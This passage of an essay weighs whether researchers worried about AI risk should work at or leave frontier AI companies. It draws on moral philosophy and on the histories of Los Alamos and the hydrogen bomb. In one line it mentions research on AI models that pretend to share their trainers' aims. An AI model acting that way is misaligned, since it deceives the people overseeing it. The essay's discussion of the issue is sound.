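The rule counts only results, which the philosopher Bernard Williams considered the flaw in such reasoning. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973) he describes George, who has a doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague tells him that if he refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples, who will push the research along faster.

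George's *r* is greater than 1. If it were 1.2 and *c* were 20, refusing would be worth −4. Utilitarians, who judge an act by whether it produces the best results overall, would tell him to take the job. Williams disagrees. He argues that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do, and that a person can't be expected to set aside his deepest commitments whenever someone else's plans change which choice has the best results.

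George is more like a worried capabilities researcher than like Carlsmith. The only good George can do in the laboratory is to work slowly, while Carlsmith expects his own work to be useful. Carlsmith accepts that good results may not be enough to make a job permissible. He has a reasonably strong intuition that safety researchers such as Hubinger are right to work at Anthropic, but he doesn't claim to have settled the question. 80,000 Hours usually reasons about results, but its position on harmful work is close to Williams's. Its guide says there is a strong common-sense case against doing work you believe is harmful, even if it would get done without you.

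Jonathan Glover's "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975) separates two excuses that people tend to confuse. One is that my contribution is too small to matter, and the other is that someone else would make it if I didn't. To test the first excuse, Glover imagines a hundred villagers, each with a bowl of a hundred beans for lunch. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each takes one bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, yet they all go hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for his share of the total harm.

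A small share of an enormous harm can still be a large harm. Suppose 2,000 researchers together raise the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. Each one's share is 0.0005 of a percentage point, which for a population of 8 billion comes to 40,000 expected deaths.

Glover found it harder to dismiss the excuse that someone else would do it, because he too judged acts largely by their results. If another person would do exactly the same thing, refusing prevents nothing directly, though it may have side effects, such as the example it sets, which count under *v* in the rule. Glover was also suspicious of people who refuse only to avoid personal guilt while the harm goes ahead, so his view gives George less support than Williams's does.

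In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit considers two people who shoot the same man at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed him, so each shooter can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit answers that an act which makes no difference by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. Two companies are in much the same position if each would build a dangerous superintelligence whether or not the other did.

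Parfit decides who belongs to the set by looking for the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. This may give a worried insider a defence. If her company would stop as soon as its rivals did, the rivals could have prevented the harm by themselves, and she is not in the group. But the defence fails if her company would carry on. The commercial incentives Marks mentions would remain even if the competition disappeared, and a company with the market to itself might find it even harder to stop.

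### Does each new company speed up the others?

A common objection to the careful-developer argument is that every company that joins the race speeds it up. Carlsmith treats this as a key reason to think Anthropic might do more harm than good. He concludes that it probably does more good, partly because he feels worse when he imagines the present industry without it. He adds that this thought experiment can mislead, because one also has to imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

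The objection is based on a view of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each gains by pressing ahead whatever the others do. On this view, if every company secretly wishes it could slow down, joining the race is like dropping litter, which a decent person should refuse to do even if others do it. Karnofsky accepts this reasoning about litter but denies that it applies to AI. He told 80,000 Hours that too many of the players don't want to slow down, because they don't believe in the risks or don't care about them. He expects that they would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out, and would find it easier to recruit.

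Karnofsky's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that the picture may have been accurate earlier. In 2021 the leading developers were OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and their leaders were all anxious about the technology. Karnofsky agreed that worried people could have slowed progress more ten years ago by staying away, though he thought the effect would still have been moderate and the extra time less valuable. Insiders now give the race as their reason for staying, but worried people helped to start it, often for the same reason.

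People who know the industry disagree about what its leaders want. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the chief executives are desperate (testimony on openparliament.ca). He said they are scared of what they are about to build and want something to "defuse the race", but generally don't believe this is possible. If Krueger is right, the race is closer to a prisoner's dilemma than Karnofsky thinks, and an agreement might end it. Karnofsky said in 2025 that he would be embarrassed if it turned out that everyone secretly wanted to slow down.

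The letter of July 2026 suggests that the wish to slow down is more common than he supposed. It doesn't prove him wrong, since most of the industry did not sign it and he had named Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and developers in China as unlikely to agree. The companies' record since then is mixed. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training after the summer's break-ins, but that OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

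Yudkowsky and Soares distrust the race argument because some people seem to have adopted it late. AI researchers now say that China will build superintelligence if they don't, but *If Anyone Builds It* notes that people did not say this when OpenAI began. The supplement argues that someone who thought it would be terrible for either side to build it would at least bring up an international treaty. This is a fair test, and some insiders pass it. Marks signed the July letter. Carlsmith supports a global ban on building superintelligence until we understand far better how to do it safely, if it is the right kind of ban. When a reader asked why he had not signed a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition, he said he was unsure about its demand for strong public support and might still sign.

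### Reasons that suit the person who gives them

All four reasons support keeping a well-paid and interesting job. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who interviews AI researchers off the record, also heard less noble motives. In June 2026 she told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi that some researchers want to secure their own future in case AI leaves most people in a "permanent underclass".

Carlsmith and Karnofsky both admit that they have a financial conflict of interest. A reader asked Carlsmith why he would accept Anthropic shares when his work might lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that this was a real problem but decided to accept the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own security and his family. He said he would give them up if he changed his mind. Wiblin estimated that Karnofsky's family had a stake worth tens of millions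 of dollars, and conceivably hundreds of millions. Karnofsky called the concern legitimate and said of people who work at AI companies, "You shouldn't trust them."

Self-interest matters more here than in most arguments, because the conclusion depends on estimates that nobody can check. In the example above, a researcher should stay if she sets *r* at 0.95 but leave if she sets it at 0.85. A small bias would be enough to change her decision, and she might never notice it.

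One safeguard is to say in advance what would change your mind. Carlsmith says he would have a strong reason to leave if the job stopped him from writing publicly as he wants to. He also thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. Karnofsky says that if he ran such a company, he would not want to continue with an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of malice. If the signs were unclear, he would ask what a pause could achieve. But unclear signs are the most likely case, and the race argument could justify continuing every time they appeared.

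### Who remains when worried people leave

Karnofsky also considers what would happen if everyone who thinks as he does stayed away from AI companies. He expects progress would slow only slightly, because people who want to win would take the investment and much of the talent. He would welcome the slowdown but thinks the overall result would be bad.

Resignations can change a company's opinions much more than its speed. Suppose 40 of its 100 researchers are worried, and 20 of those resign. If one in ten of their replacements is worried, the company ends up with 22 worried researchers and works almost as fast as before. The replacements might well be less worried than the people who left. Sun says that "doomer" has become Silicon Valley's lowest-status label, which she thinks discourages young people from choosing safety over capabilities work, although technical safety research seems to suffer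 less. Some of the people who remained might not share the aim of keeping humans in charge. One man told her he was more worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be running the show, though she doesn't think his view is common inside the companies.

Losing 18 worried researchers does damage only if they were achieving something, and *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such employees rarely do. To steer a company from inside, a safety-minded employee has to reach an influential position without adopting the company's outlook, push against its economic incentives, and survive the backlash. At OpenAI, many of the people who might have done this left, some because they lacked support. The post concludes that "this game was already played, and the incentives won". People who sincerely believe they must stay to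 keep their influence may therefore be mistaken.

But a company may need only a few such people. Karnofsky mentions an argument from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that about ten people who care about safety could make a very big difference inside a careless company. He suggests that eight or nine in ten safety-minded people should join the most responsible company they can find, leaving one or two for the others. If too many joined the worst companies, those companies would lose a reason to improve. His impression is that people who chose the company that needed them more have mostly been disappointed.

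His prediction about a mass departure also leaves out the effect of leaving in public. In 2025 he thought more people speaking their minds would change almost nothing, because he did so constantly with little result. But the following year, Coxon's thread alarmed the companies. If many respected researchers resigned together and explained why, *v* might be large enough to outweigh the loss of their influence inside.

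### Should worried people take these jobs?

People who want to reduce the risk face the same choice before they join. 80,000 Hours recommends some jobs in safety research, governance and information security, and thinks a person in such a job can reduce the risk even at a company that is making things more dangerous overall. It also warns that the great majority of jobs at these companies speed up AI progress, including those in marketing and product design. It generally advises against work whose main effect is to bring forward AI powerful enough to transform society, though it allows exceptions.

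In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, Koehler (2024) explains that 80,000 Hours revised its original guide because events over the intervening year had made it more concerned about these jobs. The revised version tells readers to keep reassessing whether their work is harmful and to be willing to leave. It adds that colleagues may gradually talk them out of their fears, and that pay can keep them in a job after they think they should go. A more recent 80,000 Hours page, *What should you do next?*, tells people already at a frontier company that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". Its examples include current OpenAI employees who obtained commitments from the company by raising concerns, but also former employees who now do safety work elsewhere.

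The forum post's answer to engineers who ask about such jobs is always "No". It praises some of the companies' safety research, including Anthropic's work on models that pretend to share their trainers' aims, but argues that most safety work there "enables or excuses continued scaling", meaning building ever larger models. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. This began as a safety technique and made chatbots marketable. The 80,000 Hours guide uses the same example and accepts that the technique probably sped up the field. Its guess is still that much alignment research lowers the risk overall.

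The post also gives reasons to doubt that a worried person should join in order to sound the alarm later. Companies will probably reserve their most alarming information for senior staff. A whistleblower may wait too long because she can usually act only once before her employer keeps her away from sensitive work. There may also never be a single piece of evidence that outsiders recognise as proof.

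Some insiders say "better me than the alternative". The post grants that they may be replaceable, but replies that they are overlooking policy work and independent research, where they could do more good. This is a better answer than denying that they are replaceable. The guide agrees that good alternatives now exist, but says that access to the newest models still makes some work more effective inside. Carlsmith would add that the world needs safety research as well as limits on AI development, because most such limits are meant to give researchers time to make AI safe.

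The two sides agree much more about capabilities jobs. The guide says that training larger models on more data, known as pretraining, probably contributes most to the acceleration it advises people to avoid. Coxon was working on pretraining when he resigned. A worried person who still does this work can appeal to Clune's view of the benefits or to the race, but will find little support from the charity, even though it sends other worried people to the same companies.

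## Los Alamos, 1943 to 1945: who left and why most did not

Many of the physicists who built the first atomic bomb joined because they were afraid that Germany would get one first. Albert Einstein gave President Roosevelt this warning in 1939, as the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) recounts. The project that followed employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak, and most of them did not know what they were making. The scientists knew at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where Robert Oppenheimer directed the design of the weapon from 1943. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb, so anyone at Los Alamos who was there only to forestall Hitler could have asked to leave.

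Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, is the only scientist historians know of who left Los Alamos on grounds of conscience. He left in December 1944 and published his reasons in a 1985 essay. He shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for his work against nuclear weapons.

### How Rotblat joined and left

Rotblat realised in early 1939 that splitting uranium atoms might set off an enormous explosion. He tried to put the idea out of his mind, "like a person trying to ignore the first symptoms of a fatal disease", as he wrote in the essay quoted in The Independent. That August he asked his old professor in Warsaw, Ludwik Wertenstein, whether he should work on it. Wertenstein found nothing wrong with the physics and said he would never do such work himself, but would not tell Rotblat what to do. Within days Germany invaded Poland. In November Rotblat proposed a study of the bomb to James Chadwick,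 who ran the Liverpool laboratory where Rotblat worked.

Rotblat had persuaded himself that Britain needed a bomb only so that it could threaten to retaliate if Hitler used one. Miller (2005), in *leaving manhatten project*, reproduces Rotblat's explanation and adds that Rotblat never imagined using the weapon, even against Germany. He later thought his reasoning foolish, because a defeated Hitler with an atomic bomb would probably have used it whatever the consequences.

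Chadwick led the British scientists who joined the Manhattan Project, and Rotblat followed him to Los Alamos in early 1944. His doubts began at once. In the National Security Archive's 1998 *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalls seeing how much money, labour and equipment the Americans needed and concluding that Germany could not match it during the war. But he could not rule out that the Germans had found a shortcut, so he unhappily kept working.

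In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the US Army, came to dinner at the Chadwicks' house, where Rotblat was lodging. Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, according to the *Rotblat Account*, an extract from Rotblat's essay on the website of the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany, and Rotblat felt that Groves was betraying an ally.

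Rotblat admitted that he could not vouch for Groves's exact words, and his versions differ. The Department of Energy's *Joseph Rotblat* draws on a 1986 interview in which he said Groves had called subduing the Russians the "whole purpose" of the project. Three years later he told the historian Martin Sherwin that Groves had called it one purpose, a much less startling remark for a general. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, finds the story plausible, though a little "too perfect". Groves gave it some support in 1954, when he testified that he had come to regard Russia as the enemy about two weeks after taking charge and had run the project on that basis.

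Rotblat stayed for another eight months after the remark, as Groves's biographer Stan Norris pointed out in a comment on Wellerstein's post. During those months Rotblat talked often with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who came to his room in the mornings to hear the BBC news and warned him of a nuclear arms race between East and West. But the news about Germany made him decide to leave, as Rotblat told a contributor to The New York Review of Books by e-mail shortly before he died in 2005.

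The date Rotblat heard that news is uncertain. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, his 1989 conversation with Sherwin, he says Chadwick told him in October 1944. Sherwin queried the date because the Alsos mission, an American team investigating German nuclear research in Europe, had not yet found its main evidence. Rotblat insisted he was right, saying Chadwick saw intelligence before others did. The Department of Energy's account puts the conversation with Chadwick in November. In either case, Rotblat knew before most of his colleagues.

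#### The security file

When Rotblat asked to leave, the head of security at Los Alamos showed Chadwick a thick file on him. According to the file, Rotblat was a spy who planned to return to England, join a flight to Soviet-held Poland and parachute in with the secrets of the bomb. The evidence came from his trips to Santa Fe to see a woman named Elspeth Bobbs. Rotblat said that he had been helping someone in distress and that Chadwick knew of the visits, though they broke a security rule. The agents had recorded dates for conversations that he could prove never took place, and the security chief conceded that the file was worthless.

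He nevertheless ordered Rotblat not to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat told the contributor to The New York Review of Books that officials had threatened to arrest him if he did. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed on the cover story that Rotblat was leaving because he was worried about his wife, Tola, whom he had left in Poland. He really was worried, as he had heard nothing from her for years. In 1945 he learned that the Nazis had murdered her.

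Joseph Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. During the journey, a box of his research notes and letters vanished between Washington and New York, and he never recovered it. *Joseph Rotblat*, from Voices of the Manhattan Project, reports that an accusation of spying kept him out of the United States until 1964.

#### Doubts about the story

Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, calls the departure far more complicated than the essay suggests, "but no less noble". In a talk summarised by Wellerstein, Brown argued that the British had reasons to want Rotblat gone. Several French scientists on the project wanted to visit their former chief in Paris, a known Communist, and this had caused a quarrel between London and Washington. It suited Chadwick to remove foreigners from the British team, and Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. Chadwick also had work for him. *The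 physicist who fought war and cancer* (Brown, 2025) quotes a letter in which Chadwick saw "very obvious advantages" for British nuclear physics in Rotblat's return to Liverpool.

Rotblat (1985) says near the beginning of *Leaving the bomb project* that he has left out personal matters, and that "their exclusion does not mean that they are unimportant". His conscience, his missing wife and the convenience of his superiors may all have favoured his leaving, in which case it is impossible to say which was decisive. According to Brown, he went on teaching nuclear physics for some years to people he knew would work on Britain's own bomb.

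The claim that Joseph Rotblat was the only one to leave on moral grounds is uncertain. Officials hid his reason behind a cover story, and he kept it private until he wrote an essay four decades later. If a colleague left for the same reason under a similar cover story and never wrote about it, we would not know. Others left for different reasons. Edward Condon, the laboratory's associate director, resigned in 1943 after about six weeks, mainly over the security rules.

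Rotblat, the one man now famous for leaving the work, stayed for most of 1944 despite sincere doubts. Anyone who had watched him that summer and concluded that he had no serious objection would have been wrong.

### Why his colleagues stayed

In his essay, Rotblat gives several reasons why other scientists stayed. The one he heard most often was scientific curiosity: people wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some were willing to put off the debate until the war with Japan was over, because the bomb might save many American lives. Others agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared that saying so would damage their careers. Rotblat thought all these people together were a minority, and that most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide what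 to do with it.

He could not easily survey his colleagues. Security had forbidden him to discuss his decision once he had made it, so he relied on earlier conversations and on others held long afterwards. His colleagues' own statements support part of his account and add an explanation he did not give.

Richard Feynman, who was in his twenties at Los Alamos, told the BBC in 1981 that he had begun for a good reason, the German threat, and had then become absorbed in the work. When Germany was defeated, it did not occur to him to reconsider. "I simply didn't think," he said, and he called this immoral. People who stop asking whether they should continue, as Feynman did, can stay without having a reason to.

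The work was also enjoyable. Victor Weisskopf, another physicist there, remembered "a heroic period of our lives", as quoted in Lizka's post about Rotblat on the Effective Altruism Forum. In *Day After Trinity*, a documentary held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, Freeman Dyson, who met many of the younger staff after the war, says it had been the most marvellous time of their lives. Fear for a career does not come up in any of these recollections, though people may be less ready to admit that motive in themselves than to see it in their colleagues.

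#### Robert Wilson's meeting

Robert Wilson, a pacifist before the war, led the laboratory's cyclotron group, in which Rotblat worked. He describes how he acted on his doubts in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson’s Interview*, recorded in 1982. Some time between January and April 1945, he put up notices for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget", meaning the bomb. Oppenheimer warned him that he would get into trouble with military intelligence. Wilson replied that it was none of their business and invited Oppenheimer to come.

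About twenty people met in a cold building to discuss why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was almost won. Oppenheimer came and dominated the discussion. He reminded them that delegates would soon gather in San Francisco to found the United Nations. If nobody outside the project knew about the bomb by then, the delegates would design the peace without knowing the most important fact about future wars. The group also suspected that the army would try to keep the weapon secret after the war. They agreed that they should build the bomb and demonstrate it, so that a real peace would be possible.

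Wilson called this conclusion a "rationalization". The San Francisco conference opened on 25 April 1945 and ended on 26 June with the signing of the United Nations Charter, but the first test of the bomb did not take place until 16 July. The delegates therefore finished their work without the knowledge that Oppenheimer had argued they needed. The scientists' old reason for continuing had already lapsed, and the new one lapsed within months, but they kept working.

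The argument that the bomb would make the peace safer can still hold after a missed deadline, because the bomb might influence later negotiations. But that flexibility is a weakness in a reason for staying, because people can't use the reason to decide when to stop if no date or event would ever make it fail.

In the same documentary, made a few years before Rotblat's essay appeared, Wilson says he would like to think that he would have walked away when Germany was defeated, and cannot understand why he did not. He recalls that leaving was not under discussion, and that he knew of nobody who had suggested it or done it. Rotblat had left Wilson's own group for that very reason. Because of the order to keep quiet, Wilson evidently still did not know this more than thirty years later. If Rotblat had been free to explain himself, Wilson's group would at least have known that leaving was possible.

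#### Whose reason had gone?

Contrary to the usual account, the German threat did not end for everyone in late 1944. Norris says that Groves tried to limit news about Germany to keep the scientists working, and Wilson remembered understanding how little the Germans had achieved only when the war in Europe ended. Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, less than ten weeks before the test. Many people at Los Alamos therefore had much less time than Rotblat to reconsider, and that time came when the work was most intense. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that the laboratory had never worked harder to speed things up than in the months after the German surrender.

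Some scientists had joined to help America win the war, and they had as much reason to stay in June 1945 as in 1943 because the United States was still fighting Japan. Wilson says in the documentary that he had caught a "patriotic fever" and would have done anything necessary to get on with the war. Rotblat had joined only to deter Hitler, so the war with Japan gave him no such reason to stay.

In the 1998 interview he also says that colleagues who had wanted the bomb as a deterrent came to believe they might have to use it to end the war in the Far East. He attributed this to the psychology of war, in which people abandon their moral values. The change can also be defended as a response to new circumstances, since a quick end to the fighting would have saved lives on both sides. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a group has found a better reason for its work or has looked for a reason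 to keep doing it. Psychologists study the second pattern as escalation of commitment. Wilson himself called the argument a rationalization, though with decades of hindsight.

### Objections that stayed secret

Some of the scientists who stayed also voiced objections. The best-organised objections came from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which had designed the reactors that made plutonium for the bomb. By the spring of 1945 the laboratory had largely finished its main task, so its staff had more time than those at Los Alamos to think about what would happen next.

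James Franck, a German Nobel laureate at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, had joined the project on the condition that he could present his views on the use of the bomb to someone at the highest level of government when the time came. In June 1945 he chaired a committee of seven, including the physicist Leo Szilard and the chemist Glenn Seaborg, that wrote what became known as the Franck report. The report argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for more than a few years, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control. It proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or a barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations. The forecast of a short American monopoly proved accurate when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

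Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June but could not see Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, so he left it with Stimson's office. Arthur Compton, the head of the Chicago project, attached a note objecting that Franck's committee had not considered the lives that using the bomb might save. The government's advisory body on the bomb, the Interim Committee, had already recommended on 1 June that the United States use it against Japan without warning. Its scientific panel of Oppenheimer, Compton, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence considered a demonstration and wrote on 16 June that it could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The panel acknowledged that other scientists disagreed. Five days later the Interim Committee confirmed its recommendation.

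Szilard then tried a petition to President Truman. In its final version, dated 17 July, he and 69 colleagues asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless he had made the surrender terms public and Japan had refused them. Szilard doubted that the petition would change the decision, but he thought it important for many scientists to put their moral opposition on record.

Szilard also sent copies of his petition to Los Alamos and asked Edward Teller to collect signatures there. Teller consulted Oppenheimer, who, by Teller's later account, opposed the idea. Teller wrote to Szilard that he had no hope of clearing his conscience and that no amount of protesting "will save our souls". He also argued that having worked out this dreadful thing by accident did not entitle scientists to a voice in how to use it. Teller evidently thought the work was terrible, but he neither left nor signed. Some people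 at Los Alamos may have protested, since the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History records that Lilli Hornig, a chemist there, signed a petition for a demonstration of the bomb.

Szilard gave his petition to Compton, who passed it to the army on 24 July. Groves held it until 1 August, then sent it to Stimson's office. The order to drop the bomb had gone out on 25 July. Truman never saw the petition, and the first bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August. The government kept the text secret for more than a decade.

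#### The Chicago poll

The army wanted to know how widely people shared Szilard's opinion. At Compton's request, Farrington Daniels, the director of the Metallurgical Laboratory, polled 150 of its scientists on 12 July 1945. He asked each to choose among five ways of using the new weapon.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use it in whatever way is militarily most effective in bringing a prompt surrender with the fewest American casualties | 23 | 15% |
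| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Make no military use of it, but demonstrate it publicly | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

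Of the scientists polled, 85% opposed an immediate all-out attack, and 61% were willing to begin by using the bomb in Japan. Both figures include the largest group, which chose an ambiguous option. A "military demonstration" might mean an explosion over empty country or the destruction of a naval base and everyone in it. Compton told the army that this option matched his own preference, and he had served on the panel that saw no alternative to direct military use. Only 19 of the 150, or 13%, chose an option that ruled out military use altogether. The poll results went to Washington in the same package as the petition, too late to affect the order.

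In 1944 Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before it was ready, hoping to prevent an arms race. That September they rejected the idea and agreed to investigate him in case he leaked secrets. Two other scientists at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, gave information to the Soviets without permission.

None of these objections changed the decision to bomb Japan. The objectors may have had some effect on diplomacy, because the scientific panel also advised telling the Soviet Union and other allies about the weapon before using it. At Potsdam on 24 July, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force.

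These failures don't show that leaving would have worked better. A resignation from Chicago in July 1945 would have delayed nothing, since the laboratory had largely done its part. Secrecy would also have kept the person from publicly explaining why they left. In the rule for deciding whether to stay, *v*, the extra good done by leaving in public, was therefore close to zero.

### People who refused to join

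Some physicists refused to join the project in the first place. Lise Meitner, who had helped explain nuclear fission, was a refugee in Sweden with poor research facilities when she was invited to join. She answered, "I will have nothing to do with a bomb," according to NTI's *The Physicist Who Wanted No Part in a Bomb*. Marnham writes in *Shadow of the Bomb* that Max Born also refused. Franco Rasetti, who had worked closely with Fermi in Rome, declined too.

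Mental Floss' *I Will Have Nothing to Do with a Bomb!* includes Isidor Rabi among those who refused, because he turned down Oppenheimer's offer to make him deputy director. Rabi had disliked bombing since he saw pictures of a Japanese air raid on Shanghai, and he told Oppenheimer that he did not want a weapon of mass destruction to be the culmination of three centuries of physics. He also believed that radar, which he was developing in Massachusetts, would do more to win the war. His refusal was only partial, since he visited Los Alamos regularly as an adviser and watched the first test.

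In February 1943, Oppenheimer replied to Rabi that he would take a different stand if he shared Rabi's view of the project, but he did not think the Nazis left them any choice. Two years later, the Nazis no longer forced that choice, but Oppenheimer argued at Wilson's meeting that the work should go on.

Some of the scientists most likely to leave Los Alamos never joined. Meitner, for example, objected strongly enough to refuse, so she does not appear among the worried people there. Counting only insiders would therefore make physicists as a whole look more willing to work on something they feared than they were.

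### How many doubters were there?

Nobody counted the doubters at Los Alamos, so we don't know what share of them quit. One man is known to have left. About twenty people came to Wilson's meeting, but attendance is a poor estimate of the number of doubters because Oppenheimer was one of the twenty, some of the others may have come out of interest, and people with serious doubts may have stayed away because of the security officers.

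The Chicago figures are larger, but most of them, including those from the petition and the poll, measure views on how to use a bomb that already existed, while Rotblat objected to continuing the work. A scientist could object to destroying a city without thinking it had been wrong to build the weapon. Even the 19 people who wanted no military use may have been glad that America, and not Germany, had built it first.

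The Chicago scientists are good evidence against the argument that people who keep working in a field don't really believe it is dangerous. They wrote their warnings in secret documents addressed to their own government, with no product to sell and no public to impress. Szilard was already under surveillance, so speaking up was more likely to harm him than help him. It is hard to see why they would have pretended to be worried, yet they stayed on the project. Their case shows that sincere people can stay, but not how many usually do.

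The conditions also made leaving unusually difficult. A scientist who resigned in 1945 might have felt that he was abandoning soldiers fighting in the Pacific, and he could not have told his colleagues or the press why he was going. Rotblat was freer than most because he answered to Chadwick, not Oppenheimer, had a laboratory to return to, and had thought about the morality of the bomb for months before anyone recruited him. Lizka adds that he was less involved in social life at Los Alamos than the Americans were. We expect more doubters would leave in peacetime, with other employers hiring and journalists ready to listen, but we cannot estimate how many more from the wartime record.

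Whether a scientist counts as having stayed also depends on the date chosen. Some of the people who told Rotblat that they would deal with the moral questions after the test or after the war did so. Wilson, who was still at Los Alamos in July 1945, wrote that he did not really understand what they were making until he saw the test explosion, and that almost everyone then began to discuss its consequences. Physics Today's *the early days of pugwash* describes how, after the bombing of Japan, scientists formed groups that became the Federation of American Scientists, which campaigned for international control of nuclear energy. Wilson helped organise these groups. He also gave up weapons work for good and, according to Hiroshima & Nagasaki Remembered's *Robert Wilson (1914-2000)*, refused any further work that required a security clearance.

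## Divided loyalties among weapons scientists and officials

Hans Bethe, a physicist who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, went back to teaching after the war. In April 1950 he published an article arguing that it was morally indefensible for the United States to treat the hydrogen bomb as just another weapon, but he began working on the bomb that summer.

Hirschman wrote mainly about loyalty to one organisation at a time, but a weapons scientist usually has several loyalties. Loyalty to his country may make him want to build a weapon before an enemy does, while concern for humanity gives him a reason not to build it at all. He may feel that leaving would mean deserting his colleagues, and as a scientist he may badly want to know whether the weapon will work. People in this position have refused the work, done it under protest, passed secrets to the other side, or waited years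 before telling the public.

### The 1949 report against the hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and other American scientists called for a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy nuclei. The Super would use an atomic bomb to fuse nuclei of heavy hydrogen. This fuel was cheap and designers could keep adding it, so only the weight that a plane or ship could carry limited the size of the explosion.

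The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers about a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The advisers, the General Advisory Committee chaired by Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October 1949. None of the eight members present endorsed the programme, though they thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a weapon within five years.

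Six members of the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wrote that the Super, or hydrogen bomb, "might become a weapon of genocide" and that nobody should ever produce it. They argued that if the Soviets built one and used it, America could retaliate just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed a separate annex, in which they called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the United States to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it, and thought other countries could probably detect a test even without inspectors. The six would have renounced the weapon unconditionally, while other members first wanted to see how the Soviet government responded.

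The same committee asked for a greater effort to make battlefield atomic weapons and was not satisfied that the country was producing enough material for bombs. Its members seemed to have found a way to satisfy both loyalties by defending the country with atomic bombs while sparing humanity the larger weapon. Senator Brien McMahon, who wanted the Super, attacked this position by asking how a moralist could distinguish between destroying a city with a week of firebombing, a hundred atomic bombs or one hydrogen bomb (Galison and Bernstein, 1989, *In Any Light*). Lee DuBridge, one of the six, asked in reply why anyone would make a bad situation a thousand times worse.

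President Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that the United States would try to build the hydrogen bomb. Fermi and Rabi's proposed pledge not to build it would probably have failed. Garwin and Gottfried (2005) report in *Hans in War and Peace* that Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that his government would never have considered such an agreement. But the committee's majority had not relied on Soviet restraint, because they thought atomic bombs were enough to deter an attack. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, spent years developing hydrogen bombs, but he concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee had been basically correct.

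### Opponents who then worked on it

Galison and Bernstein found that most of the leading scientists repeatedly changed their minds about the hydrogen bomb, though historians often describe two fixed camps, one for it and one against it.

| Period | Fermi | Oppenheimer | Teller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1944 to mid-1945 | For | For | For |
| Late 1945 | Against | Against | For |
| 1947 to September 1949 | For | For, with doubts | For |
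| October 1949 | Against | Against | For |
| From 1951 | Worked on it part-time | Accepted it | For |

Fermi and Oppenheimer mostly changed their positions in response to events. They turned against the weapon after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, returned to it when talks on international control failed, and opposed it again when the first Soviet test threatened to start an arms race. By the autumn of 1950 Fermi was doing calculations for the bomb he had called evil a year earlier. He had condemned it in a secret report, so he can hardly have been seeking publicity. He also believed, reluctantly, that America would have to build the weapon if the Soviets did.

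Some scientists refused for longer. In March 1951 the physicist John Wheeler asked Richard Feynman, his former student, to join a hydrogen bomb group at Princeton, telling him he would make more difference there than anywhere else in the country. Feynman declined. His reasons may not have been purely moral, since he had already planned a year in Brazil, but after that appeal he couldn't have told himself that someone else would do the work just as well.

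Wheeler had not wanted to join either. He was still undecided when he stayed with Niels Bohr, who had urged Churchill and Roosevelt to avoid an arms race. At breakfast Bohr asked him whether he imagined for one moment that Europe would be free of Soviet control without the bomb, and Wheeler later went to Los Alamos.

#### Bethe's reasons

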